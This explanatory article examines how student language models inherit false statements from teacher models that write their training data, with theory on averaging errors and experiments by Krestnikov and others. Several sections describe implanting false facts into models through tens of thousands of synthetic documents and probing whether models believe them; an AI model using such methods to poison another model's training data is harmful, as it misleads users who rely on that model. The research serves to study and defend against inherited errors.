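# How Language Models Inherit Factual Errors from the Models That Write Their Training Data

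## How a teacher model's text becomes a student model's knowledge

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by repeatedly picking a token according to those probabilities. Developers set the probabilities by training the model on large amounts of text. People wrote most of that text at first, but developers now add synthetic data, which is training text that another model wrote. The model that supplies the text is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Distillation means training the student to imitate the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists uses of distillation that include moving a larger model's abilities into a smaller one and combining several specialist models in one. A student can also be as large as its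 teacher, or larger.

Teacher models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce fluent but false statements that their sources or training data don't support. If such a statement is included in a student model's training text, the student may later give it as its own answer, making it an inherited error.

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a teacher model for a short biography of Marta Oldenkott, a minor crystallographer whose birth date, 9 May 1911, appears in only one obituary. The teacher writes that she was born on 3 June 1908, and the biography goes into a student model's training set. Training on it raises the probability that the student assigns to "1908" after her name. Someone later asks the student how old Oldenkott was in 1950. The biography doesn't address that question, but the student answers it using the wrong birth year.

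### Why a good teacher still gets dates wrong

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. This is a random error, since the answers disagree. A teacher that gave 3 July every time would be making a systematic error. The difference matters because random errors can partly average out in a student.

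Kalai and colleagues start by assuming that the training corpus contains no false statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a date that its corpus lacks. By Alan Turing's "missing mass" estimate, the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. A corpus in which many birthdays appear only once therefore lacks many others. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

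The formal version holds with at least 99% probability when the facts are arbitrary:

$$H + \delta \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here H is the model's error rate, δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, s is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the term with W subtracts about half a percentage point and the term with N about one and a half, which gives a lower bound of about 18% before subtracting δ. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, because when δ is large, rescaling the model's probabilities could lower the training loss.

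A model that always answers "I don't know" falls below the floor but has a large δ. So the result applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is not inevitable for other systems. They attribute its persistence after further training to how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten they reviewed give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess can gain points but never lose them. Most teachers have had further training, and whether one declines to date Oldenkott's birth depends on what it learned there, though a request for a complete biography does little to encourage declining.

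### What the training loss rewards

A basic data pipeline has no step that would catch the false date. *It's All Training* (2026) describes two published methods of this kind. EntiGraph has a model write about the relations between entities in a source document, and the model can add claims that aren't in the source. Active Reading has no explicit step for verifying facts. Citing earlier studies, the paper says that both methods pass the teacher's hallucinations on to the student.

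Training then adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss. For a text *y* that follows a prompt *x*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\,\sum_{a \in V} q_t(a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The term π_θ(a | x, y_<t) is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, gives to token *a* at position *t*, given all the tokens before it. *V* is the vocabulary, and q_t is the target probability distribution over it. When developers train the student on the teacher's text, q_t gives probability one to the token at position *t* in that text, so the loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for that token.

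Suppose a year is a single token. A student that gives "1908" a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that token; at 50% the loss is 0.7. A student trained on the obituary that gives "1911" a probability of 60% has at most 40% left for "1908", so its loss is at least 0.9. Training will push it away from the right answer, because the loss depends only on the probability the student gives the token in the text, not on whether that token is true.

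Developers with access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them. If the teacher gave 40% to 1908, 15% to 1911 and spread the rest over other years, the student learns all of these figures, including the 15% for the correct year. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a teacher's text as a closely related method, distillation with sampled tokens, which avoids computing the full distribution at every position. A single biography of Oldenkott gives only one sampled year, but the years across thousands of biographies would reflect the teacher's proportions.

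In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text instead of the teacher, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for that text. This helps when the student produces a passage no teacher would have written, but it doesn't add to the teacher's knowledge of Oldenkott.

### From a sentence in the corpus to an answer

Several stages of training use the same text-matching loss. Pretraining builds a base model from scratch on a very large body of documents, and continued pretraining trains a finished base model on more documents. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples, often questions with answers, mainly to teach the model how to respond. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning as a poor way to teach new facts, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a fact reliably and fine-tuning is short. Repetition can make up for that.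 In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on a mix of 8,000 facts it had not known and 8,000 it had, until it answered about 95% of the new ones correctly.

A model may memorise a sentence and still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, a birth city and four other attributes. They pretrained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people and then asked about the other half. When each person had only one fixed biography, accuracy could be as low as zero even though the model had memorised the text. Accuracy was much higher when the biographies came in several wordings or with their sentences shuffled. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models'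 internals and found that varied text leads a model to store the attributes with the person's name, whereas a single version leads it to spread them over the words of the biography, so it cannot retrieve them when a question is worded differently.

All those people were fictional, so the finding should also apply to false claims when the student has no competing date. A student that sees a single biography of Oldenkott might only be able to complete the familiar sentence. If the teacher retells her life in ten styles, the student can also recall the facts when asked in other ways. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that kind of rewriting for rare facts, but it isn't always necessary. When pretraining included the question-and-answer examples, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people for whom it had seen only one biography. Training on plenty of varied text about "celebrities"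 also made facts about everyone else easier to retrieve.

When a model sees a fact during training also affects whether it retains it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a small model as it trained on similar biographies and tested it on each person's facts in wordings it had not seen for that person. The model first learned which dates and cities are common overall. Its progress then stalled, for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before it began to link particular dates to particular names. They conclude that the final model does not retain data it saw before the end of the stall.

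### Three outcomes

After training on the false biography, the student may repeat the teacher's specific claim, become more likely to invent claims of its own, or show no effect.

Specific repetition is inherited error in the strict sense. The evidence for it is a match between the student's error and the teacher's, because a student that dates Oldenkott's birth to 3 June 1908 is unlikely to have picked that day by chance. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched pretraining corpora for the sources of models' false statements. They often found the exact names of non-existent software packages that models had recommended. When models gave the wrong colleges for US senators, the correct information was often in the corpus. The package errors look inherited, but the college errors don't. Even for the packages, finding the name in the corpus shows only that the model could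 have copied it.

Greater readiness to invent is harder to spot, because the new falsehoods need not resemble anything in the training text. The training claims need not even be false. Becker and colleagues built fine-tuning sets with the same prompts, the same number of answers and the same number of refusals, and varied the share of claims that the base model already knew. The resulting models then wrote biographies of 500 real people:

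| Known claims in training answers | Claims supported by evidence | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The comparison somewhat favours the first model, because the percentages exclude refusals and that model declined to answer about the people it knew least about. Its refusals are still part of the effect, since a model trained on answers beyond its knowledge continues to give them. Training on an equal mix of known and unknown claims was almost as bad as training on unknown claims alone. An invented birth date is nearly always new to the student, so it counts as an unknown claim.

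Kaplan and colleagues found a second kind of damage. As their model learned the unfamiliar facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew that were not in the training set fell by about 15 percentage points. Training on familiar facts alone caused no such fall. They trace the loss to interference between similar names. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, a model starts to misplace real cities such as Milan. Training on a million invented place names lowered accuracy by up to 39 points, while training on a million random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. A purely behavioural account, in which models simply pick up the habit of answering, does not easily explain this difference, since both sets contained the same number of unknown facts. But interference and the habit of answering may well both be at work, since Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of old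 knowledge and Becker and colleagues measured the accuracy of free writing.

Training on documents about one false fact can also make models worse at telling real entities from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report this effect in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, where the entities in the test had nothing to do with the false fact.

Sometimes the student doesn't learn the error. The biography may have appeared too early in training, appeared only once, or contradicted a well-established date. The training method can also affect whether the student learns it. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts.

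### How to tell what a student believes

Here, a model "believes" a claim if, when tested, it states the claim, prefers it to the alternative and uses it across differently worded questions. The simplest test is a direct question, but this misses any change too small to alter the model's top answer. If training raises the probability of the wrong date, "1908", from 1% to 30% but the correct date, "1911", remains more likely, the student's top answer is still correct.

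Comparing the probabilities of the two years detects that shift, but one year can come out ahead even if the student has learned nothing about the date, so researchers need the same comparison from before training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with events that happened after the model's training data ended. Even before further training, the model tended to favor the false version of these events because it sounded more likely than what had really happened.

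A third approach gives the model a task that depends on the claim. For each of 24 false facts, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 model-written documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then asked for smart-oven code, safety protocols for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models generally relied on the false facts in such tasks, except for the most blatant ones.

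These measures can disagree about a single model. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse-cube law (the real law is inverse-square). It used the false law to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. A researcher would have reported a firm belief from the physics problems alone and no belief from the critique alone. A model's direct answers can also differ from its practical decisions. Plausible falsehoods held up much better than implausible ones under critique and in debate with a second model, and a slightly wrong birth date for an obscure scientist is highly plausible.

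Sutradhar and Roger argue that behaviour alone cannot prove belief, since a model may learn to act on a claim that it still represents as false. They therefore also measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in a model's internal activity while it answers. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, those words registered weakly for that fact and more strongly for other false facts. Using simple classifiers on internal activity, Slocum and colleagues could separate most implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, though not the most plausible ones. They do not conclude from this that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the classifiers may be detecting quirks of model-written documents, which use more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

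## Theory: which teacher errors average out and which survive

Suppose a teacher answers the same question many times, giving the right answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. A student trained on these answers may later be wrong 40% of the time or never, depending on how it picks an answer from the probabilities it has learned.

### Frequency matching

Averaged over many answers to the same question, the training loss is

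$$-\sum_a q(a)\,\log \pi(a) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here q(a) is the share of the teacher's answers that are *a*, and π(a) is the student's probability for *a*. Training the student cannot change the entropy H(q), which depends only on the teacher. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. With enough data and capacity, the student therefore reaches its lowest loss by matching the teacher's frequencies, which are 60% for the right answer and 10% for each wrong one. If several teachers write the data, the student learns the average of their distributions, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence*.

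A student that samples from these probabilities is wrong 40% of the time, like its teacher. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a student cannot outperform its best teacher if all the teachers answer every question equally often. A student that always gives its most probable answer (greedy decoding) is right every time. Sampling at a reduced temperature T falls between these two methods, with the chance of each answer proportional to π(a) raised to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer has a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and the wrong answers together have 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, so the student is right 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the teachers and observed its benefits in chess models.

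Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They simulated writers who each knew a fixed share of a set of fictional facts and had random errors in place of the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model, on ten million paragraphs by these writers. With 100 writers who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers'. The set-up made errors more likely to average out, because the researchers drew each writer's errors independently and evenly from the possible wrong answers.

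Now take a second teacher, which is always right on 90% of questions and always gives the same wrong answer on each of the other 10%. On those questions the student learns to give the wrong answer a probability of one, so it produces that answer at any temperature, and more data from this teacher won't correct it. This student is wrong on 10% of questions, even though the first teacher, with only 60% accuracy, can produce a perfect student. A teacher's accuracy is thus a poor guide to the accuracy of a greedy student, which depends on the share of questions on which the teacher's most common answer is right.

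An error can also survive when the teacher makes it only some of the time. A teacher might write biographies of Marta Oldenkott that give her birth year as 1908 with 40% probability and as 1911, the correct year, with 15%. A student trained on thousands of these biographies would still give 1908 as its top answer.

### Small samples and facts stated once

Frequency matching assumes many samples. With only a few, the most common answer in the data may not be the teacher's most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and the teacher is right 60% of the time, the chance that most of five samples are right is

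$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

A majority vote over five samples raises accuracy from 60% to only 68%. It takes 25 samples to reach about 85% and 101 to reach about 98%. When the teacher is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 32% with five samples.

Small samples are more useful when the teacher's errors are spread over several wrong answers. If the same teacher is right 60% of the time but has four equally likely wrong answers, the most common answer among five samples is right about 84% of the time, with ties broken at random. Two right answers out of five can be enough, because the three wrong ones often differ from one another.

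When a fact appears only once in the training data, the student sees only one of the teacher's possible answers and has nothing to average. Over many such facts, the teacher that is right 60% of the time writes a false answer 40% of the time. Greedy decoding cannot correct these errors, because the data don't show what the teacher would have written on another attempt. A random error that enters the corpus once therefore has the same effect on the student as a systematic one.

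Facts stated only once also cause a separate problem, even when every statement is true. The lower bound on hallucination from Kalai and colleagues grows with the share of facts that occur exactly once, a result that goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested this relationship with very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. The models were trained on true facts about films, and the experiment varied how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts seen exactly once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. A student trained on a synthetic corpus with one biography for each of a million obscure people would have both problems, since it would copy the teacher's one-off mistakes and have little repetition to keep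 it from inventing its own.

### Noisy labels

Long before language models, researchers studied much of this as the problem of training a classifier when some labels are wrong. *Label Noise* (2024), by Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, traces the simplest version to Angluin and Laird (1988). This version assumes that errors don't depend on the example and that every wrong label is equally likely. With enough data, a learner can then ignore the noise and still find the right classifier.

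The noise can be heavy. If there are K possible labels and a share η of the labels is wrong, the right label has a frequency of 1 − η and each wrong one has η/(K − 1). The right label is the most common as long as

$$\eta < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

which is the condition that *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives for its own training method. With five possible answers, up to 80% of the labels can be wrong. A teacher that was right 21% of the time would qualify, though with each wrong answer at almost 20%, the student would need a very large number of samples to tell them apart.

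Real noise is rarely this even. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) states the weakest condition under which a perfect fit to the noisy labels still gives the right top answer, which is that the most likely noisy label must be the most likely true one for every input. Zhu and colleagues study what happens when some inputs fail this condition. When the true label is the second of three, a learner can recover it from noisy labels with frequencies of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but not if the noisy label is always the third, because the data then contain no usable signal. If a share ε of inputs may lack a usable signal and there are K possible labels, no method that learns from the noisy labels alone can guarantee an extra error rate below (K − 1)ε/K. For the teacher that is consistently wrong on 10% of questions, with five possible answers each, this limit is 8%. A learner that knew which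 questions those were and guessed at random on them would do about as well.

Image classifiers can learn from data in which most labels are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and their best network still classified 91% of test images correctly. More noise raised the number of correctly labelled images the network needed to reach 90% accuracy, from about 2,000 when there were 10 random labels for each to 10,000 when there were 50. When some false labels were more common than others, accuracy suffered little until the most common false label became about as frequent as the true one.

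This tolerance only partly carries over to facts. Thousands of images of a seven share a shape, so a network can pool their labels and average out the mistakes. Different people's birthdays share no such structure, so the network can average out errors only across statements about the same person.

### What correction requires

Averaging can correct a teacher's error only if the student is trained on several independent samples of the teacher's answer, and the teacher's errors are dispersed enough that the right answer is the most common. If either condition fails, the student needs evidence from another source. Ordinary choices in a data pipeline can undermine both conditions.

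Samples are not independent when they share a source. A developer might have the teacher write a fact sheet about Oldenkott and then ten biographies based on it. If the fact sheet gives the wrong year, 1908, all ten biographies will probably repeat it, and they count as one sample of the teacher's knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that retelling a fact in several ways makes it easier to retrieve, so the varied wording may even make the error worse. A false date in the prompt has the same effect as one in the fact sheet.

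Low-temperature generation has mixed effects. At a temperature of zero, the teacher writes its most probable answer every time. If that answer is right, a single text is enough, and the student avoids the errors that sampling would have introduced. If it is wrong, an uncertain error becomes a uniform one. In 100 biographies of Oldenkott written at a temperature of 1, about 40 would say 1908 and 15 would say 1911. Adding 26 real documents with the correct year would make 1911 the more common answer. At a temperature of zero, all 100 biographies would say 1908, and it would take 101 real documents to outnumber them. (This assumes that the student gives every document equal weight.)

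Removing duplicates, a routine step in preparing training data, can erase the right answer's lead over the wrong ones. Suppose a teacher answers a question 100 times in the same short format, giving the right answer 60 times and four wrong answers 10 times each. Deduplication leaves one copy of each answer, so the right answer's share falls from 60% to 20%, the same as each wrong answer's. A filter for exact copies would keep biographies that are worded differently, but a stricter filter might remove them. Miao and Kearns also question blanket deduplication, because repeating as little as 5% of training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% in their experiments. However, all their examples were true, and repeating a false statement would raise its frequency too.

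Whether errors disperse depends on the teacher, and there is evidence that many don't. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples for each trivia or science question that a model got wrong and counted how often all 15 repeated the same wrong answer. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, these consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common in larger models, while scattered errors were much rarer. If this holds for newer models, a better teacher will make fewer errors, but more samples will be unable to fix a larger share of them.

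The test overstates consistency somewhat because Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 80% and four other answers 5% each. At 0.5, it produces the wrong answer 98.5% of the time, and all 15 samples agree about 79% of the time. At 1, it produces the wrong answer only 80% of the time, but that would still be the student's top answer.

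Many current teachers write out their reasoning before they answer, which also affects the dispersal of their errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two models without changing their parameters and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. This rate would be 25% for the teacher with four equally likely wrong answers and 100% for one with a single consistent error. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons across models and benchmarks, including from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. But concentrated errors only matter when the right answer appears in fewer than half of the samples, and reasoning also made such problems about 2.7 times rarer. The study used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the effect on plain recall of dates may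 differ.

Using a second teacher is one way to disperse errors. In Tan and colleagues' study, a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one model consistently got wrong. The overlap can be much greater on multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Even if the second teacher makes different errors, the first teacher's error may remain the most common answer. If one teacher always gives the wrong year, 1908, and another gives 1911 in 60% of its texts and scattered answers in the rest, an equal mixture contains 50% for 1908 and 30% for 1911.

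The mixture works better when each teacher writes mostly about the topics it gets right. If two teachers are each always right on one of two topics and always wrong on the other, and each writes 90% of the text on its own topic, a student that samples would be right 90% of the time, although each teacher is right on only half of the questions. The rule that a sampling student cannot beat its best teacher does not apply here, because the teachers do not answer every question equally often. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two teachers, a sampling student can beat both only if the teacher that is more accurate on a question tends to contribute more of the answers to it.

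Finally, the student's pretraining data may contain independent evidence, such as Oldenkott's obituary or a paper that mentions her age. Correct examples of a general rule can also help the student answer questions the teacher got wrong, though this is more plausible for arithmetic than for birthdays. However, Krestnikov (2026) found in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that models could favour correct solutions over equally frequent random errors but mostly not over a consistent false rule.

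### What full probabilities preserve

A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities doesn't need to estimate them from samples. For the question the teacher answers correctly 60% of the time, a single training example gives the student all five probabilities, the same information as an unlimited number of sampled answers. A greedy student would be right even if the teacher's one sampled answer was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, however, that developers usually have only the text from proprietary models.

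Training on a teacher's probabilities rather than single labels helps by reducing noise. Menon, Rawat and colleagues made this argument for classifiers in *A statistical perspective on distillation* (2021). They judge a teacher by the quality of its probability estimates, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) proves that training on the true probabilities and training on single labels drawn from them lead to the same ideal student. But only single labels keep pushing the student in conflicting directions once it has reached that ideal. The benefit shrinks and eventually disappears as the teacher's probabilities become less accurate.

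Language models seem to gain most from a teacher's probabilities where the next token is most uncertain. In an experiment in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), a small GPT-2 student learned from a medium-sized GPT-2 teacher on web text sorted by how uncertain a model's predictions were. On every subset, learning from the teacher's probabilities took fewer steps than learning from the text alone, and the reduction was largest on the most uncertain subset. This doesn't show that the student learned more facts, since a next word can be uncertain because many words would fit.

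Training on the teacher's full probabilities also doesn't correct a false statement already in the text. The teacher computes its probabilities for each token from everything before it. If a biography wrongly gives Oldenkott's birth year as 1908, the student can still learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to other years. But when a later sentence gives her age in 1950, the teacher's probabilities will favour 42, the age that fits the false year.

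Copying the teacher's probabilities also doesn't help when the teacher's top answer is wrong. A student that copies the teacher's 15% for the correct year, 1911, may be easier to correct later, but it still answers 1908. If the teacher gives 1908 a probability of 99%, at most 1% is left for the correct year. Some developers raise the temperature during distillation, which flattens the probabilities but doesn't change their order.

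Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, separate the two kinds of error in a simple linear model. The student's expected squared error has one term for the teacher's systematic deviation from the truth, one for noise in the teacher's answers and one for noise in the measurements used to test the student. Averaging k answers per question divides the answer-noise term by k and leaves the systematic term unchanged. They also trained small language models on a teacher's answers to biomedical questions. Training on five answers per question instead of one raised the students' average similarity to the reference answers from 0.319 to 0.353, where 1 means that the vectors representing the two answers' meanings point in the same direction. The gain is small, and similarity in meaning is a weak test of factual accuracy, because two sentences that differ only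 in a birth year can score as nearly identical.

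## Training experiments where the truth is known

A student trained on web text may give a wrong birth year that came from its teacher, from a web page, or from neither. To isolate the effect of errors in the training data, researchers need a corpus in which they know every error. Krestnikov built such corpora from mathematics problems, using a computer program as the teacher.

### Problems solved rightly and wrongly

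Each of the 5,000 problems in the main corpus appears with one correct and one wrong worked solution. For example, one problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus the errors are random, such as a last step that reads 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another version, the wrong solutions to every problem of the same type use the same false rule. For brackets the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, so the answer becomes 2x + 5. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each version. Correct and wrong solutions are equally common in both, so a difference between the models must come from the form of the errors rather than their number.

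A student that only matched frequencies would give the correct solutions half of the probability. Krestnikov tests this with the share

$$S = \frac{p(c)}{p(c) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i)}$$

where p(c) is the model's probability for the correct solution and w₁ to wₙ are all the wrong solutions that the error program could have produced for that problem. Frequency matching gives a share of exactly 50%.

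The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which can be misleading. Suppose a model gives 50% probability to the correct solution and 10% to each of five wrong ones. Its probability is split evenly between right and wrong answers, so it has no preference for the truth, yet the correct solution is five times as likely as any wrong one it is compared with. The model's inability to predict which error will come up therefore looks like a preference for the correct solution.

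With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share. When the correct solution was compared only with the wrong solution in the corpus, its share was 77.6%, and it was the more probable of the two in 87.4% of cases. These simpler tests overstate the effect, measured as the distance above 50%, by a factor of three to four. With a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, solved either correctly or incorrectly, the correct solution's share was 59.4%.

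It is less clear how large a model has to be to show the effect. On the main corpus, models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters had shares of only 18.6% to 44.1%, but on the second corpus the advantage appeared at 12 million parameters. A model that has not learned the arithmetic also spreads its probability over wrong answers, so a low share doesn't mean that the model favours errors. In a related test, the smallest model reached only 64.1% after training with no false solutions, while the largest reached 99.7%.

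Adding more random errors did not remove the advantage. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, frequency matching would give a 20% share of correct solutions, but the 86-million-parameter model gave 36.1%.

Krestnikov also had the models write solutions by greedy decoding. The largest model solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the consistent rule. Much of this gap may be because the random errors were dispersed and so averaged out. Both scores were well below 100%, partly because models of this size never got multi-step arithmetic right.

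### When the errors follow a rule

Against the consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four model sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter text tends to receive a higher probability. The models therefore showed no preference between the true and false rules. The training data applied each false rule to many problems, and each was as easy to learn as the true one.

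The outcome then depends on how often the false rule appears. Using the smallest model and the second corpus, Krestnikov varied the share of solutions that followed the false rule. When the share was 60%, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one on 72% of problems. This rose to 85% of problems at a 70% share and 90% at an 80% share. Comparing only two solutions is fair here because each problem has only one possible false solution.

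Errors can also follow a rule that is hard to learn. To test this, Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on problems whose wrong answers came from a fixed table of ten offsets. For example, if the table assigned an offset of 7 to numbers ending in 3, the corpus would give 23 × 14 as 329 instead of 322, and it would add 7 to the correct answer whenever the first number ended in 3. Harder versions chose the offset from the last digits of two or three numbers. The hardest rule used the sum of all the numbers in the problem to choose from a larger set of wrong answers.

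| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From the sum of all the numbers | 53.2–56.1% |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 47.6–48.8% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 48.6–49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| No wrong answers in training | 96.4–99.0% |

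(Only the two smallest models trained on the versions with two and three digits.)

The rule based on the sum is completely systematic, but the models never learned it, and its errors had about the same effect as random ones. So a teacher's systematic error may act like a random one if the student can't learn the pattern behind it. A teacher that gives Marta Oldenkott's birth year as 1908 in every biography produces a much simpler pattern, because the student only has to link one year to one name.

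The share below 50% for the one-digit rule is harder to interpret. The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer selected by the rule, by about 65% to 35% at 474 million parameters. The low share comes from the other wrong answers in the set. The models may have shifted towards the false system or may just have been less sure of the correct answer, and the saved results are not enough to tell which. The training problems also differed between the random and one-digit versions, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic.

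### An exception and three withdrawn claims

Models can favour the truth over a false rule even when that rule is consistent. In a separate experiment, Krestnikov varied the number of constants a false rule required, from 1 to 64. With a single constant, the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size tested, ranging from 55.6% at 86 million parameters to 63.0% at 12 million. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule produce this result.

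The experiment was meant to test an explanation based on compression. True mathematics needs only a few rules, while a set of unrelated errors takes much more information to store. If training favours whatever compresses best, truth's advantage should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. The first version of the paper claimed that it did, that models scored below chance against consistent errors, and that models of every size preferred truth to random errors.

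Krestnikov has withdrawn all three claims. The first rested on comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. When the smallest model trained on a mixture of ten false rules instead of two, the correct solution won 90% of these comparisons, up from 79%, but its share of the probability against all possible errors fell from 47.8% to 38.7% because the probability was divided among more wrong answers. Compression remains a possible explanation for the advantage over random errors, but the experiments don't measure compression.

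Mathematics also differs from facts such as birthdays, which follow no rule. The closest test to ordinary facts used Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov replaced names, places and dates. When every replacement followed one fixed mapping, models preferred the genuine paragraph only 45.9% to 48.7% of the time, so they again failed to correct consistent errors. Random replacements could not be scored properly because even paragraphs with a single replaced item had about 2,800 possible false versions, and a model trained only on genuine text assigned the true version at most 5.6% of the probability. It is therefore unknown whether the nine-point advantage over random errors extends to facts.

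### Errors that cluster in one text

Each of Krestnikov's problems is separate, but false statements in real text may come in groups, for example when a teacher model invents most of a biography. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied what a model learns from such groups. Each of their training examples contained two statements about unrelated subjects. In 99% of examples both statements were true, and in the other 1% both had random answers.

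A one-layer model memorised the true answers within about 1,000 training batches. At that point, it gave the true answer in the second statement a probability close to one even when the first statement was false. After about 7,500 batches, its internal activity began to distinguish true first statements from false ones, and it gave the true answer in the second statement a lower probability when the first was false. This reduces the loss because the second statement in an example is more likely to be false when the first is.

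A student might learn in this way to keep a teacher's unreliable documents apart from its other knowledge. It would then answer a plain question correctly and repeat falsehoods mainly after other falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. In statements about the language a person speaks, the correct answer was less than a quarter as probable after two false sentences as after two true ones.

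However, "true" in these training experiments means the answer that appears most often for a subject. If most biographies of Oldenkott give 1908, the same process would treat 1908 as true and the obituary that gives 1911 as unreliable.

### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

In all these experiments a program produced the errors. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) instead used a real teacher model and added a third model, the oracle, whose output counts as correct by definition. The oracle was Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters). In the main experiment it summarised 25,000 news articles, and the researchers fine-tuned both the teacher (800 million parameters) and the student (250 million) on these summaries. The student then learned from the teacher's full probabilities on 200,000 articles, without any more summaries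 from the oracle.

During this training, Tiapkin and colleagues measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on articles set aside for testing. Each distance measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to text. Developers can normally measure only the distance from the teacher, since they have no oracle.

As the student trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on one fixed set of teacher summaries, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also stop getting closer to the teacher on new articles.

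For example, suppose the oracle gives a word a probability of 50%, the teacher gives it 60%, and the student starts at 40%. As the student's probability rises to 60%, it keeps getting closer to the teacher's, but after 50% it moves away from the oracle's.

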